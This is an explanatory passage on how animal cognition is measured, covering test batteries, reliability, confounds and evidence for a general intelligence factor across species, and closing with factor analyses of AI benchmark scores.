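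Even a sensible theory can assign a task to the wrong domain. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017, Behavioral and Brain Sciences) gives the example of spatial reversal learning, in which an animal learns that food is always on the left, and then the experimenter moves it to the right. Some researchers count this as a test of spatial cognition, while others count it as a test of inhibition, because the animal has to stop doing what used to work. Two animals may even solve the same task in different ways. Burkart and colleagues therefore recommend identifying the domains from the data, by seeing which tasks the same individuals tend to do well on, instead of sorting the tasks beforehand.

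When Herrmann's group later analyzed the chimpanzees' and children's scores in this way, the scores did not divide neatly into physical and social. Researchers still have to decide in advance what to sample, because no analysis can find a domain for which nobody included a task, and one task is not enough to show that a separate ability exists. The primate battery has only one social learning task, so its scores could never reveal a social learning domain.

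A domain's name can also mislead. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the tasks to thirteen long-tailed macaques and five olive baboons. The macaques beat both ape species on the theory of mind scale, averaging 0.59. Few researchers would conclude that macaques understand minds better than chimpanzees do. The macaques followed the experimenter's gaze upward on 57 percent of trials, compared with 22 percent for the chimpanzees in the earlier study, but following a gaze may be little more than a reflex. Schmitt and colleagues kept the scale's name for comparison but warned that an animal can solve most of the scale's tasks without any idea of what another individual is thinking.

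### How different the tasks really are

Many early batteries for rodents consisted mostly of mazes. An animal with a good sense of direction will do well on five mazes, but its scores are little evidence of any other ability. One study that Burkart and colleagues review gave mice five water-escape tasks and cautioned against reading much into the results because the tasks were mainly spatial. Later researchers often used a more varied set for mice: learning to fear a signal, avoiding something unpleasant, telling smells apart, and finding a way through a dry maze and a pool. These tasks differ in the senses a mouse uses and in what motivates it.

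The primate battery covers more topics than a set of mazes, but its sixteen tasks are less varied in procedure than their number suggests. In the eleven tasks where guessing can work, the animal picks from two or three options. An ape that attends closely to a tray and is willing to point has an advantage throughout, whether the task is meant to test understanding of numbers or of someone's intentions. A broader battery would test each ability through different actions and rewards.

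Small details of the format matter too. Marmosets and squirrel monkeys often guess when a memory test has only two options, because half their guesses earn food. With more options, guesses earn food less often, so the monkeys have more reason to remember.

Tasks close to an animal's daily life raise another difficulty, because some individuals have practised the skills until they are automatic. A chimpanzee from a community that uses sticks readily sees a stick as a tool, while a genetically similar chimpanzee from elsewhere may not. Burkart and colleagues therefore advise against testing such skills, including tool use and understanding pointing, and prefer more elementary tasks, such as mental rotation or comparing quantities. Following this advice would remove some of the tasks on which children and apes differed most in 2007. The battery would be fairer, but less informative about the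 skills that primates use.

### Retesting the same animals

A score is of little use for ranking individuals if an animal would get a very different one next month. Psychologists measure this with reliability, the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from real differences between subjects and not from measurement error:

reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

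In *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities*, Bohn, Eckert and colleagues (2023) tested a population of 43 great apes at Leipzig Zoo every two weeks for a year and a half. The apes had to find food by its rattle, infer from a silent cup that the food was in the other one, and choose seven pieces of food over five. The researchers also recorded whether the apes followed a person's gaze and, in the second half of the study, whether they would wait twenty seconds for a larger reward.

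To separate measurement error from real change, Bohn and colleagues split each task's trials into two matching halves. Reliability was about 0.75 per half for most tasks, but only about 0.5 for comparing quantities. A full test is more reliable than half of one, and the standard formula, 2r/(1 + r), where r is the half's reliability, gives about 0.86 for most tasks and 0.67 for comparing quantities. Lasting differences between apes explained more than three quarters of the reliable variation, and the state an ape was in on a particular day explained the rest.

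The quantity task shows why a battery's purpose matters. As a group, the apes chose the larger amount more often than chance in both halves of the study, which is good evidence that great apes can tell seven from five but much weaker evidence about which apes are better at it. The results of a rule-switching task were neither stable nor reliable, and the researchers replaced it halfway through.

Retesting can also change what a task measures, so an animal's first score and its score after months of practice may both be accurate even though they measure different things. Early in the study, the apes followed the experimenter's gaze less and less often, then settled at a low but steady rate, probably because looking up never led to anything interesting. On the silent-cup task, they performed at chance for most of the first half of the study and improved in the second, when a few individuals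 suddenly got better.

High reliability doesn't prove that a task measures intelligence. An ape that never pays attention will consistently score badly, and Bohn and colleagues acknowledge that stable differences in attentiveness or motivation could explain some of the links between tasks. An ape's social group was the best predictor of its performance. The zoo had two groups of chimpanzees whose results varied largely independently, which is a reason to be wary of treating one group's average as the species' score.

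### Macphail's argument about failure

In 1982 the psychologist Euan Macphail argued that an animal may fail a task for reasons other than a lack of intelligence. It might be less motivated than an animal of another species, have poorer eyesight or be more afraid of the setting. Macphail called such influences contextual variables. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* (Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart, 2020) describes his null hypothesis as the expectation that non-human primates show no major differences in general ability. On this view, a researcher who claims such a difference must first rule out contextual explanations.

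The argument is hard to answer completely, because someone can always suggest another contextual variable. Taken to the extreme, it would prevent any failure from counting as evidence. Researchers can still make particular explanations less likely by measuring the variables involved. In one study that Burkart and colleagues describe, 43 mice did six learning tasks and 21 other tests of traits such as running speed, balance, fear and exploration. Mice that did well overall were not simply fitter or less fearful, but they did explore more. In a follow-up, anti-anxiety drugs made mice explore more without improving their learning, so boldness during testing probably did not produce the good scores.

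Herrmann and colleagues made a similar check. The children were shyer than the apes around new objects and people, so shyness cannot easily explain why the apes did worse on social tasks. However, bolder apes did better on the physical tasks, as did subjects of all three species with better impulse control.

Schubiger and colleagues argue that a fair comparison requires every subject to be able to perceive the materials, handle them and want to take part. Identical equipment can break these conditions. Most male marmosets are red-green colour-blind while most females are not, so a test with a red cup and a green cup would be fair for only some of them. Schmitt and colleagues resized the equipment for their monkeys, but all eighteen still failed to use the stick. Long-tailed macaques crack oysters with stones in the wild. The monkeys may have failed because steering a stick takes fine hand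 control, or because the task had little to do with how they normally feed.

An animal can also be compared with itself. In reversal learning, an animal is tested on the reversal only after it has reliably learned the original rule, so by then it has shown that it can see the objects and wants the food. The time marmosets take to learn the first rule does not predict how well they cope with the reversal. This is about the closest the field comes to answering Macphail directly.

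### Captive apes and home-reared children

In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) argue that the usual comparisons of apes with children cannot isolate the effect of species. In all nine studies they examined, including the one by Herrmann and colleagues, the apes and children differed in testing environment, relevant experience, recruitment method and test procedure. In eight they also differed in age. Herrmann and colleagues compared toddlers from family homes with sanctuary apes aged three to twenty-one.

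Some of these differences have measurable effects. In one study, about half of the one-year-old children pointed at an out-of-reach toy from where they were, while none of the apes gestured at food without first moving closer. But the toys were less than two metres away, and the food was six metres away. When Leavens and colleagues offered 166 chimpanzees food at distances similar to the children's, about half signalled without moving closer. In another study, children were better than apes on average at using a pointing gesture to find hidden objects, but the two apes that had grown up in human surroundings did about as well as the children.

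Herrmann and colleagues could reply that their subjects did the physical and social tasks under the same conditions. If cages or strange experimenters had lowered the apes' scores generally, the chimpanzees should have fallen behind in both domains. This is a good reply, but it is weakened by the fact that a bored chimpanzee can still get a third or half of most physical trials right by picking cups at random, while one that does nothing scores almost zero on most social tasks. Low motivation could therefore look like a social weakness, although the study found no link between temperament and social scores, which counts against that explanation.

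Experience is harder to dismiss because it would affect the social tasks in particular. The children had spent two years among people who pointed at things for them, while the apes, despite close contact with their human carers, probably had far less practice with pointing. Pointing would be a useful habit for any ape that depends on people for food, and apes and children scored almost the same on the one task where they had to point at a cup themselves.

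Leavens and colleagues recommend studying apes raised among humans, defining mental terms by observable behaviour, training apes for long periods, and sampling animals with a wider range of upbringings. Many researchers now consider it unethical to raise apes in human homes, so the number of such apes available to study is shrinking. Training is more practical. A child needs about nine months to learn to follow a pointing gesture to something nearby, and Leavens and colleagues would accept that a species lacks an ability only after very extensive training had failed. But training can also produce the automatic habits that Burkart and colleagues want to keep out of a battery. Researchers have to decide whether to measure what animals can do now or what they could learn to do.

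Comparing apes with other apes avoids the largest gap in upbringing. Herrmann, Hare and colleagues (2010) reported in *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees* that bonobos did better on theory of mind tasks, while chimpanzees did better on tool use and physical causality. A single overall score could easily have hidden both differences.

### When equal scores mean the same thing

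Psychologists who compare groups of people call the underlying condition measurement invariance: a test must measure the same thing in the same way in every group. A simple model shows what this requires. For each task, suppose that

expected score = a + b × ability

Here *a* is a subject's score at a baseline level of ability, and *b* is how much the score rises with each unit of ability. Invariance requires *a* and *b* to be the same for every group. If children have a higher *a* on pointing tasks because they have had more practice, a chimpanzee will score lower than a child with the same ability. Researchers could still rank the chimpanzees against each other, but the gap between the species' averages would partly measure practice. If *b* differs as well, a ten-point gap between two children and a ten-point gap between two chimpanzees reflect different gaps in ability.

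To check for invariance, a researcher can fit the model to both groups, force *a* and *b* to match, and see whether the fit becomes much worse. A more basic check is whether the tasks group together in the same way. In the primate battery, reviewed in *Comparative psychometrics* (Völter, Tinklenberg and colleagues, 2018), the children's scores formed three groups, roughly spatial, physical and social. The chimpanzees' scores formed two, one spatial and one that mixed physical and social tasks. The battery may therefore not measure the same abilities in both species.

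This evidence is not strong. A study of 99 other chimpanzees, which used slightly different tasks and another statistical method, found that the tasks fell into three groups more like the children's. Age may also matter, because tests of self-control and mental flexibility form a single group in preschool children but partly separate in adults. A comparison of toddlers with adult apes could therefore fail the check because of age alone.

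### Studying errors as well as successes

Leavens and colleagues also argue, more radically, that no behaviour can reveal its mental cause, because an animal might choose the right cup through insight or through simple learning. Völter and colleagues are more optimistic and suggest designing tasks in which different causes would lead to different mistakes.

Völter and colleagues give an example based on a well-known test of self-control. An experimenter repeatedly hides food under cup A and then, in full view, hides it under cup B. An animal that still reaches for A may have failed to suppress a habit, or it may not have been watching. The researchers describe adding a third cup, C, that never contains food. An animal with poor self-control should mostly choose A when it makes a mistake, while a distracted one should choose C about as often as A. The pattern of errors would differ even if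 the number of errors were the same.

Researchers can build a test battery in three steps. First, before using a task to compare individuals, they should show separately for each species that the task produces the errors their theory predicts, and that performance falls when they make the relevant demand harder. Second, they should retest the animals and keep only tasks that rank them consistently. Third, they should combine several tasks for each of several abilities. Tasks meant to measure the same ability should agree with each other (convergent validity) and agree less with tasks meant to measure something else (discriminant validity). Together these support the battery's *construct validity*, the degree to which it measures the abilities it is said to measure.

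Völter and colleagues tried part of this on data from an earlier study of self-control in 36 species. One test was the A and B task with three cups, and the other required the animal to reach around a transparent cylinder to get the food inside. Species that did well on one test tended to do well on the other. But among 192 individuals from fifteen species, those that passed the cup test did no better with the cylinder, and if anything did slightly worse. The agreement between species averages therefore may not mean that both tests measure self-control, since it could come from something else that differs between species, such as motivation. The result for individuals is not conclusive, because each animal had only one trial on the cup test, which is a very noisy measure of an individual.

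Tasks must also leave room for scores to vary. The apes scored close to zero on social learning, and all three species averaged at least 0.85 on spatial memory. Neither task is much use for telling which apes are better than others.

### What a battery needs before anyone compares scores

Judged by these standards, the primate battery does well on some points and poorly on others:

| Requirement | How to check it | The primate battery |
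|---|---|---|
| Several tasks for each domain | See whether they agree with each other more than with the rest | Partly met: social learning has one task |
| Varied procedures | Count the tasks that share a format | Weak: most involve choosing between a few options |
| Scores that can vary | Look for averages near the minimum or maximum | Mixed |
| Reliability | Retest the same subjects | Fairly good: a later study found chimpanzees' overall results stable after two years |
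| Control of contextual variables | Measure senses, movement and motivation separately | Partly met: temperament and impulse control only |
| Comparable experience | Match the subjects or train them | Not met for pointing and gaze |
| Measurement invariance | Fit the same model to every group | Doubtful |

How much of the table a researcher needs depends on the claim. A sound task and a group that beats chance are enough to show that chimpanzees can tell seven pieces of food from five. But the researcher needs nearly everything in the table to say that one species is more capable than another across several domains.

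The main practical obstacle is the small number of animals. Völter and colleagues calculate that a study needs 84 individuals to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.3 between two tasks. Bohn and colleagues put the median sample in comparative studies at seven. The dataset *EVApeCognition* combines results from 150 publications on apes in Leipzig between 2004 and 2021, but the results come from only 81 animals, 78 of which took part in more than one study.

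## What correlated test scores say about general ability

Suppose a researcher gives a sound battery of tasks to enough animals and finds that those that do well on one task tend to do well on the others. Psychologists call this the *positive manifold*, and in people it is one of the best-replicated results in their field. In 1904 Charles Spearman explained it by a "general intelligence" that contributes to every test. If Spearman was right, a varied battery can reveal a general ability, and a subject with a lot of it should also do well on tasks that nobody has tried yet. This argument goes from scores to correlations, then to a statistical factor, and then to an ability. Most of the disagreement is about the last step.

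### From scores to a factor

The researcher starts with a table of scores, with a row for each animal and a column for each task. For every pair of tasks, the researcher calculates a correlation, which is 1 if the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Six tasks give fifteen correlations, which make up the correlation matrix.

The next step is to look for a *general factor*, or *g*, a single dimension that accounts for the tendency of all the scores to rise and fall together. The simplest model is

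score = loading × g + remainder

with the scores and g both scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The loading is the correlation between the task and g. The remainder covers everything else, including skills that only this task needs and plain luck. If the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between two tasks is the product of their loadings, and the square of a loading is the share of that task's variance that g accounts for. Two tasks with loadings of 0.45 should therefore correlate at about 0.2, and g would account for about a fifth of the variance in each.

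Many animal researchers use a slightly different method, principal component analysis. It finds the weighted total of the scores that captures as much of the variation between animals as possible. If *k* tasks all correlate with each other at *r*, the first component explains

share of variance = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

The denominator is *k* because each task contributes one unit of variance. The numerator is the sum of one row of the correlation matrix, which is a task's correlation of 1 with itself plus *r* for each of the other tasks. For six tasks that correlate at 0.2, the first component accounts for 33 percent of the variance. For six uncorrelated tasks it still accounts for 17 percent, because the six components have equal shares. The 33 percent is also larger than the 20 percent that g accounts for in the one-factor model, because the component includes some of the variance in each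 task that g doesn't explain.

Small samples inflate the figure further. If 22 animals did six unrelated tasks, a few pairs of tasks would correlate by chance, and the first component would typically explain about 30 percent of the variance. Careful researchers therefore run a *parallel analysis*, comparing their result with components from random data of the same size.

The share of variance explained by the first component also depends on the number of tasks. For it to explain 40 percent, a typical figure for people, the average correlation must be about 0.25 with five tasks and 0.35 with fourteen. A mouse battery and a human intelligence test can therefore produce the same percentage even if their average correlations are quite different.

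### Studies within one species

Burkart and colleagues reviewed the animal evidence in 2017. The strongest evidence came from mice, especially from Galsworthy's and Matzel's groups. Galsworthy ran the 2002 study described below, and Matzel ran the five-task studies of 2003 and 2008.

| Year | Subjects | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 40 mice | 6 | General factor, 31% of variance |
| 2003 | 56 mice | 5 | General factor, 38% |
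| 2003 | 60 mice | 6 | No general factor; first component 19% |
| 2008 | 241 mice | 5 | General factor, 38%, plus a spatial factor in some of the mice |
| 2010 | 106 chimpanzees | 15 | Two factors, neither of them general |
| 2010 | 105 children | 15 | Three factors, none of them general |
| 2014 | 99 chimpanzees | 13 | General factor |

The formula implies that the correlations behind these percentages are modest. Their average is at most 0.17 in the 2002 study and 0.23 in Matzel's, and lower if the correlations are uneven. The 2008 result is still unlikely to be due to chance, because 241 mice is a large sample.

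The study of 60 mice may have failed to find a general factor because the team analyzed measures of activity and stress along with the tasks. In a later study of 98 mice, the same team found a general factor of 28 to 34 percent, but only after leaving such measures out. Leaving them out is defensible, since physical activity is not a cognitive skill, but it means that whether the team found g depended on what it counted as a test.

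In 2010, Herrmann's group reanalyzed results from the primate battery and found no general factor (g) in either chimpanzees or children. The result for children weakens the evidence against g in chimpanzees. Because g is best established in humans, its absence in the children suggests that the battery or the analysis could not detect it. Burkart and colleagues point out that scores on several tasks had little room to vary, and that human intelligence tests seldom include social tasks.

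Hopkins's group, which tested the other 99 chimpanzees, got different answers when it analyzed the same data with different settings. Factor analysts often *rotate* their factors, redividing the explained variance so that each factor relates strongly to a few tasks and weakly to the rest. Rotation makes clusters of tasks easier to see but tends to break up a general factor. The rotated solution for these chimpanzees seemed to contain no g, while the unrotated one contained a g that parallel analysis supported. The tasks' loadings on g ranged from 0.05 to 0.61, so g was almost irrelevant to at least one task. About half of the variation in the overall score was heritable, which suggests a real and lasting difference between the animals, though boldness could be heritable too.

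Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, gave 22 cotton-top tamarins, a small South American monkey, an unusually varied set of eleven tasks. These included reaching around a transparent barrier, telling numbers apart, following a social cue and getting food out of a puzzle. Every task loaded positively on a general factor, g, with loadings from 0.25 to 0.54. The average of the squared loadings shows that g accounted for about 13 percent of the variance in a typical task. The factor correctly identified which of two tamarins did better on a task 64.5 percent of the time, compared with about half for guessing. The lowest loadings mostly belonged to tasks that are barely cognitive, such as grabbing a swinging raisin, as one would expect if g has something to do with thinking. But the highest loading came from a task scored on a single trial, so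 the exact order of the loadings is not very reliable.

### Newer studies of dogs, pigeons and bees

In *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*, Bognár, Turcsán and colleagues (2024) tested 129 dogs on seven tasks after screening them for poor sight, hearing and mobility. After they dropped two measures that did not fit, the first factor explained 30 percent of the variation in scores. A principal component would have explained about 43 percent for the same five measures, so the choice of method can matter a lot. The factor still explained 28 percent after the researchers removed the effect of age, so old age did not create it.

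The dogs' scores also fell into two domains, individual problem solving and learning, which correlated at 0.47. In repeat tests of 72 dogs, a model with a general factor, g, above the two domains fitted best. However, with only two domains, such a model fits exactly as well as one in which the domains are simply correlated, so the study is good evidence that they are related but gives no evidence about why.

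The pigeon result is more fragile because it depends on leaving out one task. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, gave 22 birds tasks on learning pairs of pictures, adapting to reversed rewards, remembering a picture over a short delay and pecking a target quickly. With all the tasks included, no component had positive loadings on every measure. Without the speed task, the first component explained about 45 percent of the variance and all its loadings were positive. Flaim and Blaisdell left that task out because pecking speed partly measures movement and declines with age. Still, two of the four remaining measures came from the same memory task, and even four unrelated measures in so few birds would typically produce a first component explaining about 40 percent by chance.

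*Possible evidence for the Law of General Intelligence in honeybees (Apis mellifera)* (Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed three learning tasks that another team had given to two small groups of bees, about 29 that learned colours and about 21 that learned smells. The proposed law is that cognitive scores correlate positively in any animal with an organised nervous system. The bees' scores did correlate, at roughly 0.4 on average, and a single factor explained 47 percent of the variance in the colour group and 52 percent in the smell group. But a one-factor model of three tasks has three loadings with which to match three correlations, so it can nearly always match them perfectly. The scores therefore could not have shown that one factor was the wrong model.

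### How strong the correlations are overall

Pooled results are more useful than single studies with small samples, which are easy to dispute. In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) combined 555 correlations between cognitive tasks and found an average of 0.185 (95 percent confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). They also warn that careless use of methods such as principal component analysis can produce spurious conclusions.

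Supporters and sceptics of g can both cite this average correlation of 0.185, because it supports two compatible descriptions. One task accounts for about 3 percent of the variance in another, which sounds negligible. With six tasks, the formula gives a first component that explains 32 percent of the total variance, which sounds like the result of the mouse studies. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues cite a later reanalysis of Poirier's data, with some additions, in which a general factor explained 30 percent.

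A general factor can be real and still predict poorly how one animal will do on one unfamiliar task. Suppose a researcher adds up each animal's scores on six tasks that correlate with each other at 0.2, and a seventh task also correlates with each of them at 0.2. The total will correlate with the seventh task at about 0.35 and account for 12 percent of the variance in it. With fourteen tests and correlations of 0.35, which is closer to the human case, the total would account for 31 percent of the variance in a new test.

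The true relationships may be stronger than the observed ones, because noisy tests understate correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of task A × reliability of task B)

If both tasks have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.4 will appear as 0.2. This much measurement noise seems common. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, reports mostly weak correlations even between very similar tasks. Weak correlations are therefore poor evidence either that animals have separate abilities or that they have one powerful general ability.

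### Differences between species

Researchers can also compare whole species and ask whether some do better than others on all kinds of measures. Burkart and colleagues call a factor found this way *G*, to distinguish it from the *g* found among individuals of one species. The results for *G* look much stronger than those for *g*. In a 2011 study by Reader and colleagues, a single factor explained 65 percent of the variance among 62 primate species in five measures taken from published reports: innovation, social learning, tool use, deception and getting at hidden food. In 2006, Deaner and colleagues combined nine kinds of laboratory test across 24 groups of primates and reported a figure of 85 percent.

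Later authors disagree about what the 85 percent measures. Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012), in *A Modular Mind*, describe it as a share of variance. Banerjee and colleagues treat it as the rate at which the factor correctly predicts which of two groups did better, and compare it with their own 64.5 percent. On Banerjee and colleagues' reading, guessing would score about 50 percent, so the result is still strong but much less overwhelming than it sounds.

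Amici and colleagues analyzed scores from 99 individual animals of seven species, four great apes and three monkeys. The animals did up to 17 tasks in four domains: inhibition, memory, tracking hidden food as cups moved, and choosing the cloth or string attached to a reward. Differences between species that held across all domains explained 17 percent of the variance. Species differences specific to a domain explained another 17 percent, and the remaining 66 percent was error. Spider monkeys did unusually well at the cloth and string tasks, and orangutans at inhibition. Consistent differences between individuals of the same species, including those specific to a domain, explained less than 4 percent.

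Much of the contrast with Deaner's result probably comes from the range of animals. If g contributes one unit to the variance of each task and everything else contributes four, any two tasks correlate at 1/5, or 0.2. Adding animals from both extremes until g contributes four units raises the correlation to 4/8, or 0.5, and raises the first component's share of the variance across six tasks from 33 to 58 percent. Deaner's sample ran from lemurs to great apes, while the seven species in Amici's study were mostly among the better performers in Deaner's ranking. Amici and colleagues doubt that the range explains the difference, and suggest that Deaner's tests happened to favour great apes. Both explanations could be partly right.

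Averaging also removes noise. When Amici and colleagues analysed species averages instead of individuals, the general share rose from 17 to 24 percent, but the domain-specific share rose more, from 17 to 32 percent. Cleaner data therefore do not necessarily strengthen the case for G.

Evidence about species cannot replace evidence about individuals, a problem that also arose with the self-control tests in 36 species. Species that live in large groups, for example, might have evolved better memory and better social skills for separate reasons. Burkart and colleagues reply that separately evolved skills should give each species its own mixture of strengths, but in the data some species do better at nearly everything. They add that G correlates with brain size and with self-control measured in a separate set of studies. This is a reasonable argument for G across species, but g must still be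 shown among individuals within each species.

### Other reasons for scores to correlate

A general ability to reason would make scores correlate, but so would several other things. The most mundane is that the tests use similar procedures. Amici and colleagues complain that the mouse batteries are "basically all spatial", despite claims that they are diverse. Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task*, similarly argue that batteries for species other than primates rarely include social tasks and often use tasks that may depend on the same processes. An earlier study of Australian magpies found a component that explained 65 percent of the variance across four tasks, all of them physical. Defenders of g can point to the 241 mice, in which a spatial factor appeared alongside the general one instead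 of replacing it, and to the tamarins' varied battery. However, the tamarins' loadings were low, which suggests that some of the strength of g in other studies comes from using similar tasks.

Speed of *associative learning*, the ability to connect a cue with a reward, is a more serious rival explanation, because most animal tasks involve learning where the food is. According to *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, some researchers have proposed that animals' test results depend more on this kind of learning, while people are more likely to work out a rule. Flaim and Blaisdell note that simple associative learning relates to the general factor in mice and birds, but in people only harder versions clearly do. They suggest that the simple version may be hard for an animal that has never been tested.

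The best evidence that g in mice reflects more than associative learning comes from tests that seem to require other abilities. In one study of 26 mice, those with high g were better at inferring by elimination which unfamiliar object went with a new cue, and at finding an efficient route through a complex maze. But a mouse has to learn the rules of such a test before it can reason about anything, which gives fast learners an advantage.

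Temperament and motivation can also raise or lower a whole set of scores. Among marmosets and their relatives, females have outperformed males at problem solving, but males spend more time watching for danger. Their disadvantage disappeared when researchers accounted for whether they were looking at the task. In mice, the finding that anti-anxiety drugs do not improve learning is fairly strong evidence against temperament as the explanation. Matzel's group also exposed young mice to a series of new environments, which made them more exploratory as adults but did not raise their g. Primate researchers have done far less to rule out temperament and motivation.

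A deeper objection is that the factor may have no single cause. Each task could draw on several unrelated mental processes, and scores would correlate because tasks share some of them. Suppose six tasks draw on fifteen unrelated processes, and each pair of tasks shares one process that no other task uses. Each task then uses five processes, and if it uses them equally, any two tasks will correlate at one shared process out of five, or 0.2. The first component will explain 33 percent, as in the one-factor example, although no process contributes to more than two tasks. No analysis of those correlations could distinguish the two cases, however large the sample.

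An experiment could distinguish overlapping processes from something that all the tasks need. Training one of the fifteen processes would improve only two tasks, while training something common to all the tasks should improve every one. When Matzel's group gave mice demanding exercises in *working memory*, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, their general scores rose, largely because their attention improved. This counts against the extreme version of the overlap theory. It fits another theory that Flaim and Blaisdell describe, in which one weak ability is a bottleneck that limits the others. A bottleneck in attention would affect performance across tasks, even though attention is not an ability to reason.

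The *mutualism* theory holds that abilities start out separate and strengthen each other as an individual grows up. A child with a good memory learns words faster, and a larger vocabulary makes other things easier to remember. By adulthood the abilities correlate without a common cause. The theory implies that correlations should be weak early in life and grow, which researchers could check by testing the same animals repeatedly from a young age. Burkart and colleagues still call the result general intelligence, and suggest that species with larger brains have more time for this mutual help because they take longer to mature. The lack of a common cause may hardly matter for predicting adults' scores, but it would leave anyone trying to improve general ability with no single thing to improve.

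A researcher might also see little correlation between test scores and wrongly conclude that animals have only specialised abilities. Animals with a general ability may score this way if they have practised different skills, as chimpanzees from different communities have.

### Why g describes a group

Correlations between test scores are calculated across a group of subjects, so they cannot be calculated for a single animal. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* states that g is therefore a feature of the population sample and does not measure how general any one agent is. If every mouse in a colony were equally good at a hundred kinds of task, each would be very general, but g would vanish because their scores would not differ.

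An individual's g score is closer to a measure of capability than of generality, because it shows how well the individual did compared with the rest of the sample. A mouse that scores 30 on every task is just as even in its abilities as one that scores 90 on every task, but its g score will be far lower. The score also doesn't reliably separate specialists from generalists. If all the tasks have equal loadings and equal spread, it ranks subjects in the same order as their average scores, and a specialist and a generalist can have the same average.

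The score also depends on which others are in the sample. An average chimpanzee would score high in a sample made up mostly of lemurs and near the middle among chimpanzees, though its abilities would be the same. Likewise, an AI model's score on any general factor that researchers extract from a collection of models will depend on which other models are in the collection.

### The 2017 debate and the tests that could settle it

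Burkart and colleagues defined general intelligence as reasoning ability and behavioural flexibility. They treated the factor g as a possible measure of it rather than proof of it, and asked what further evidence would justify the link. In people, that evidence comes from outside the correlations among test scores. Human g correlates at about 0.72 with working memory, and predicts success at school and at work better than specific abilities do on their own. They concluded that the evidence for mice and primates fits general abilities better than purely separate ones, but that the primate evidence in particular needed more validation.

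Dozens of researchers published comments alongside the review, including Arden and Zietsch (2017). In *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, they questioned how the review used g and G, its ranking of species by cognitive ability and what it meant by general intelligence. Arden had reported a general factor in 68 border collies a year earlier, so the dispute was not about whether such factors occur. The overlap example supports the title if "evidence" means evidence that singles out one explanation. In a looser sense of the word, the title goes too far, because a general ability would be expected to produce positive correlations, and their absence across a varied set of tests would have counted against such an ability.

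The philosophers Buskell and Halina, who also commented, objected that the review used "domain-general" in several senses, including being able to learn, being able to reason, and having a mind that is not made up of separate modules. These do not always go together. In studies of grackles and New Caledonian crows, flexible behaviour was not associated with innovation or problem-solving skill. So a researcher has to say which of these a factor is supposed to measure before anyone can check whether it does.

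Burkart and colleagues proposed a series of checks and recorded which of them researchers had already made by 2017:

| Check | Rodents | Primates |
|---|---|---|
| Does the factor correlate with attention, self-control and working memory? | Yes | Between species only |
| Does training those functions raise it, when other training does not? | Yes | No |
| Does it correlate with brain size? | Yes | Between species only |
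| Does it predict success on very difficult tasks? | Yes | No |
| Does it predict success in real life? | No | No |
| Does it predict how well an individual carries a solution from one domain to another? | No | No |

Success in real life is hard to interpret as evidence of general ability, even when researchers can measure it. In one study of bowerbirds, males with higher general scores had more mating success, but another study found no such link. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* reports that test results were linked to survival in the wild, but a single useful skill, such as remembering where shelter is, could produce that link without any general ability.

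The check on transfer is more direct. A researcher would teach an animal to solve a problem in one domain, then give it a problem with the same solution in a different domain and see whether the animal uses it. Burkart and colleagues proposed comparing the results with g across many individuals. But even without that comparison, each animal's success or failure would show whether it can use what it has learned outside the setting where it learned it.

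## What happens when these methods are applied to AI models

A test of transfer is convincing only if the subject has never met the new problem. Researchers rarely know everything an ape learned before a study, but a developer chooses all of an AI agent's experience, so the agent should be easier to test. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) borrows most directly from animal research. It introduced a simulated arena where an agent moves around, handles objects and collects food, so that researchers could recreate animal cognition experiments for AI agents.

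Macphail's argument about failure applies even more strongly to AI agents. An untrained agent may fail a reasoning test simply because it cannot steer, whereas a rat can already walk around a box when it arrives at the laboratory. The arena therefore includes a playground where agents can learn to avoid obstacles and push objects before the tests begin. This makes comparisons with animals fairer, but someone has to decide when practice stops making up for skills an animal already has and becomes coaching.

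The designers also kept the test tasks secret at first. Those tasks were the basis of a 2020 competition, the Animal-AI Olympics, according to *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023). Developers cannot train an agent on tasks they have not seen, so a good score is better evidence of transfer while the tasks remain secret.

The arena suits agents that see and move. A text chatbot could take part only if someone turned the scene into words and the chatbot's replies into movements, and a poor translation could itself cause failures. Most researchers looking for general ability in AI models have instead analysed benchmark scores, which are already plentiful.

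### A general factor in benchmark scores

Once there were enough capable language models to compare, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) applied factor analysis to 29 of them across 27 tasks. It found three factors, the largest of which explained 33 percent of the variance the tasks shared. In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used principal component analysis on about 100 models. Three components captured 97 percent of the variance, and the researchers used them to predict how models would do on other tasks.

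The journal version of a study by Ilić and Gignac (2023), *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, uses scores downloaded in March 2024. From 3,862 models, they kept 591 that seemed distinct and compared their scores on twelve tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. All the correlations between tests were positive, averaging 0.73, and a general factor explained 66 percent of the variance.

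In people, test scores typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor explains 40 to 50 percent of the variance. Part of the difference between models and people is due to measurement error. Models don't get tired, and many of their tests have hundreds of questions, so the tests' median reliability was 0.97. Ilić and Gignac put the practical reliability of human intelligence tests at about 0.75 to 0.80. Correcting both average correlations for unreliability gives roughly 0.75 for models and 0.61 for people, which removes nearly half the difference. The models' tests were also less varied than a full human battery, and none measured spatial ability, for example.

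Three newer studies also found one large factor:

- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) includes an analysis of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks.
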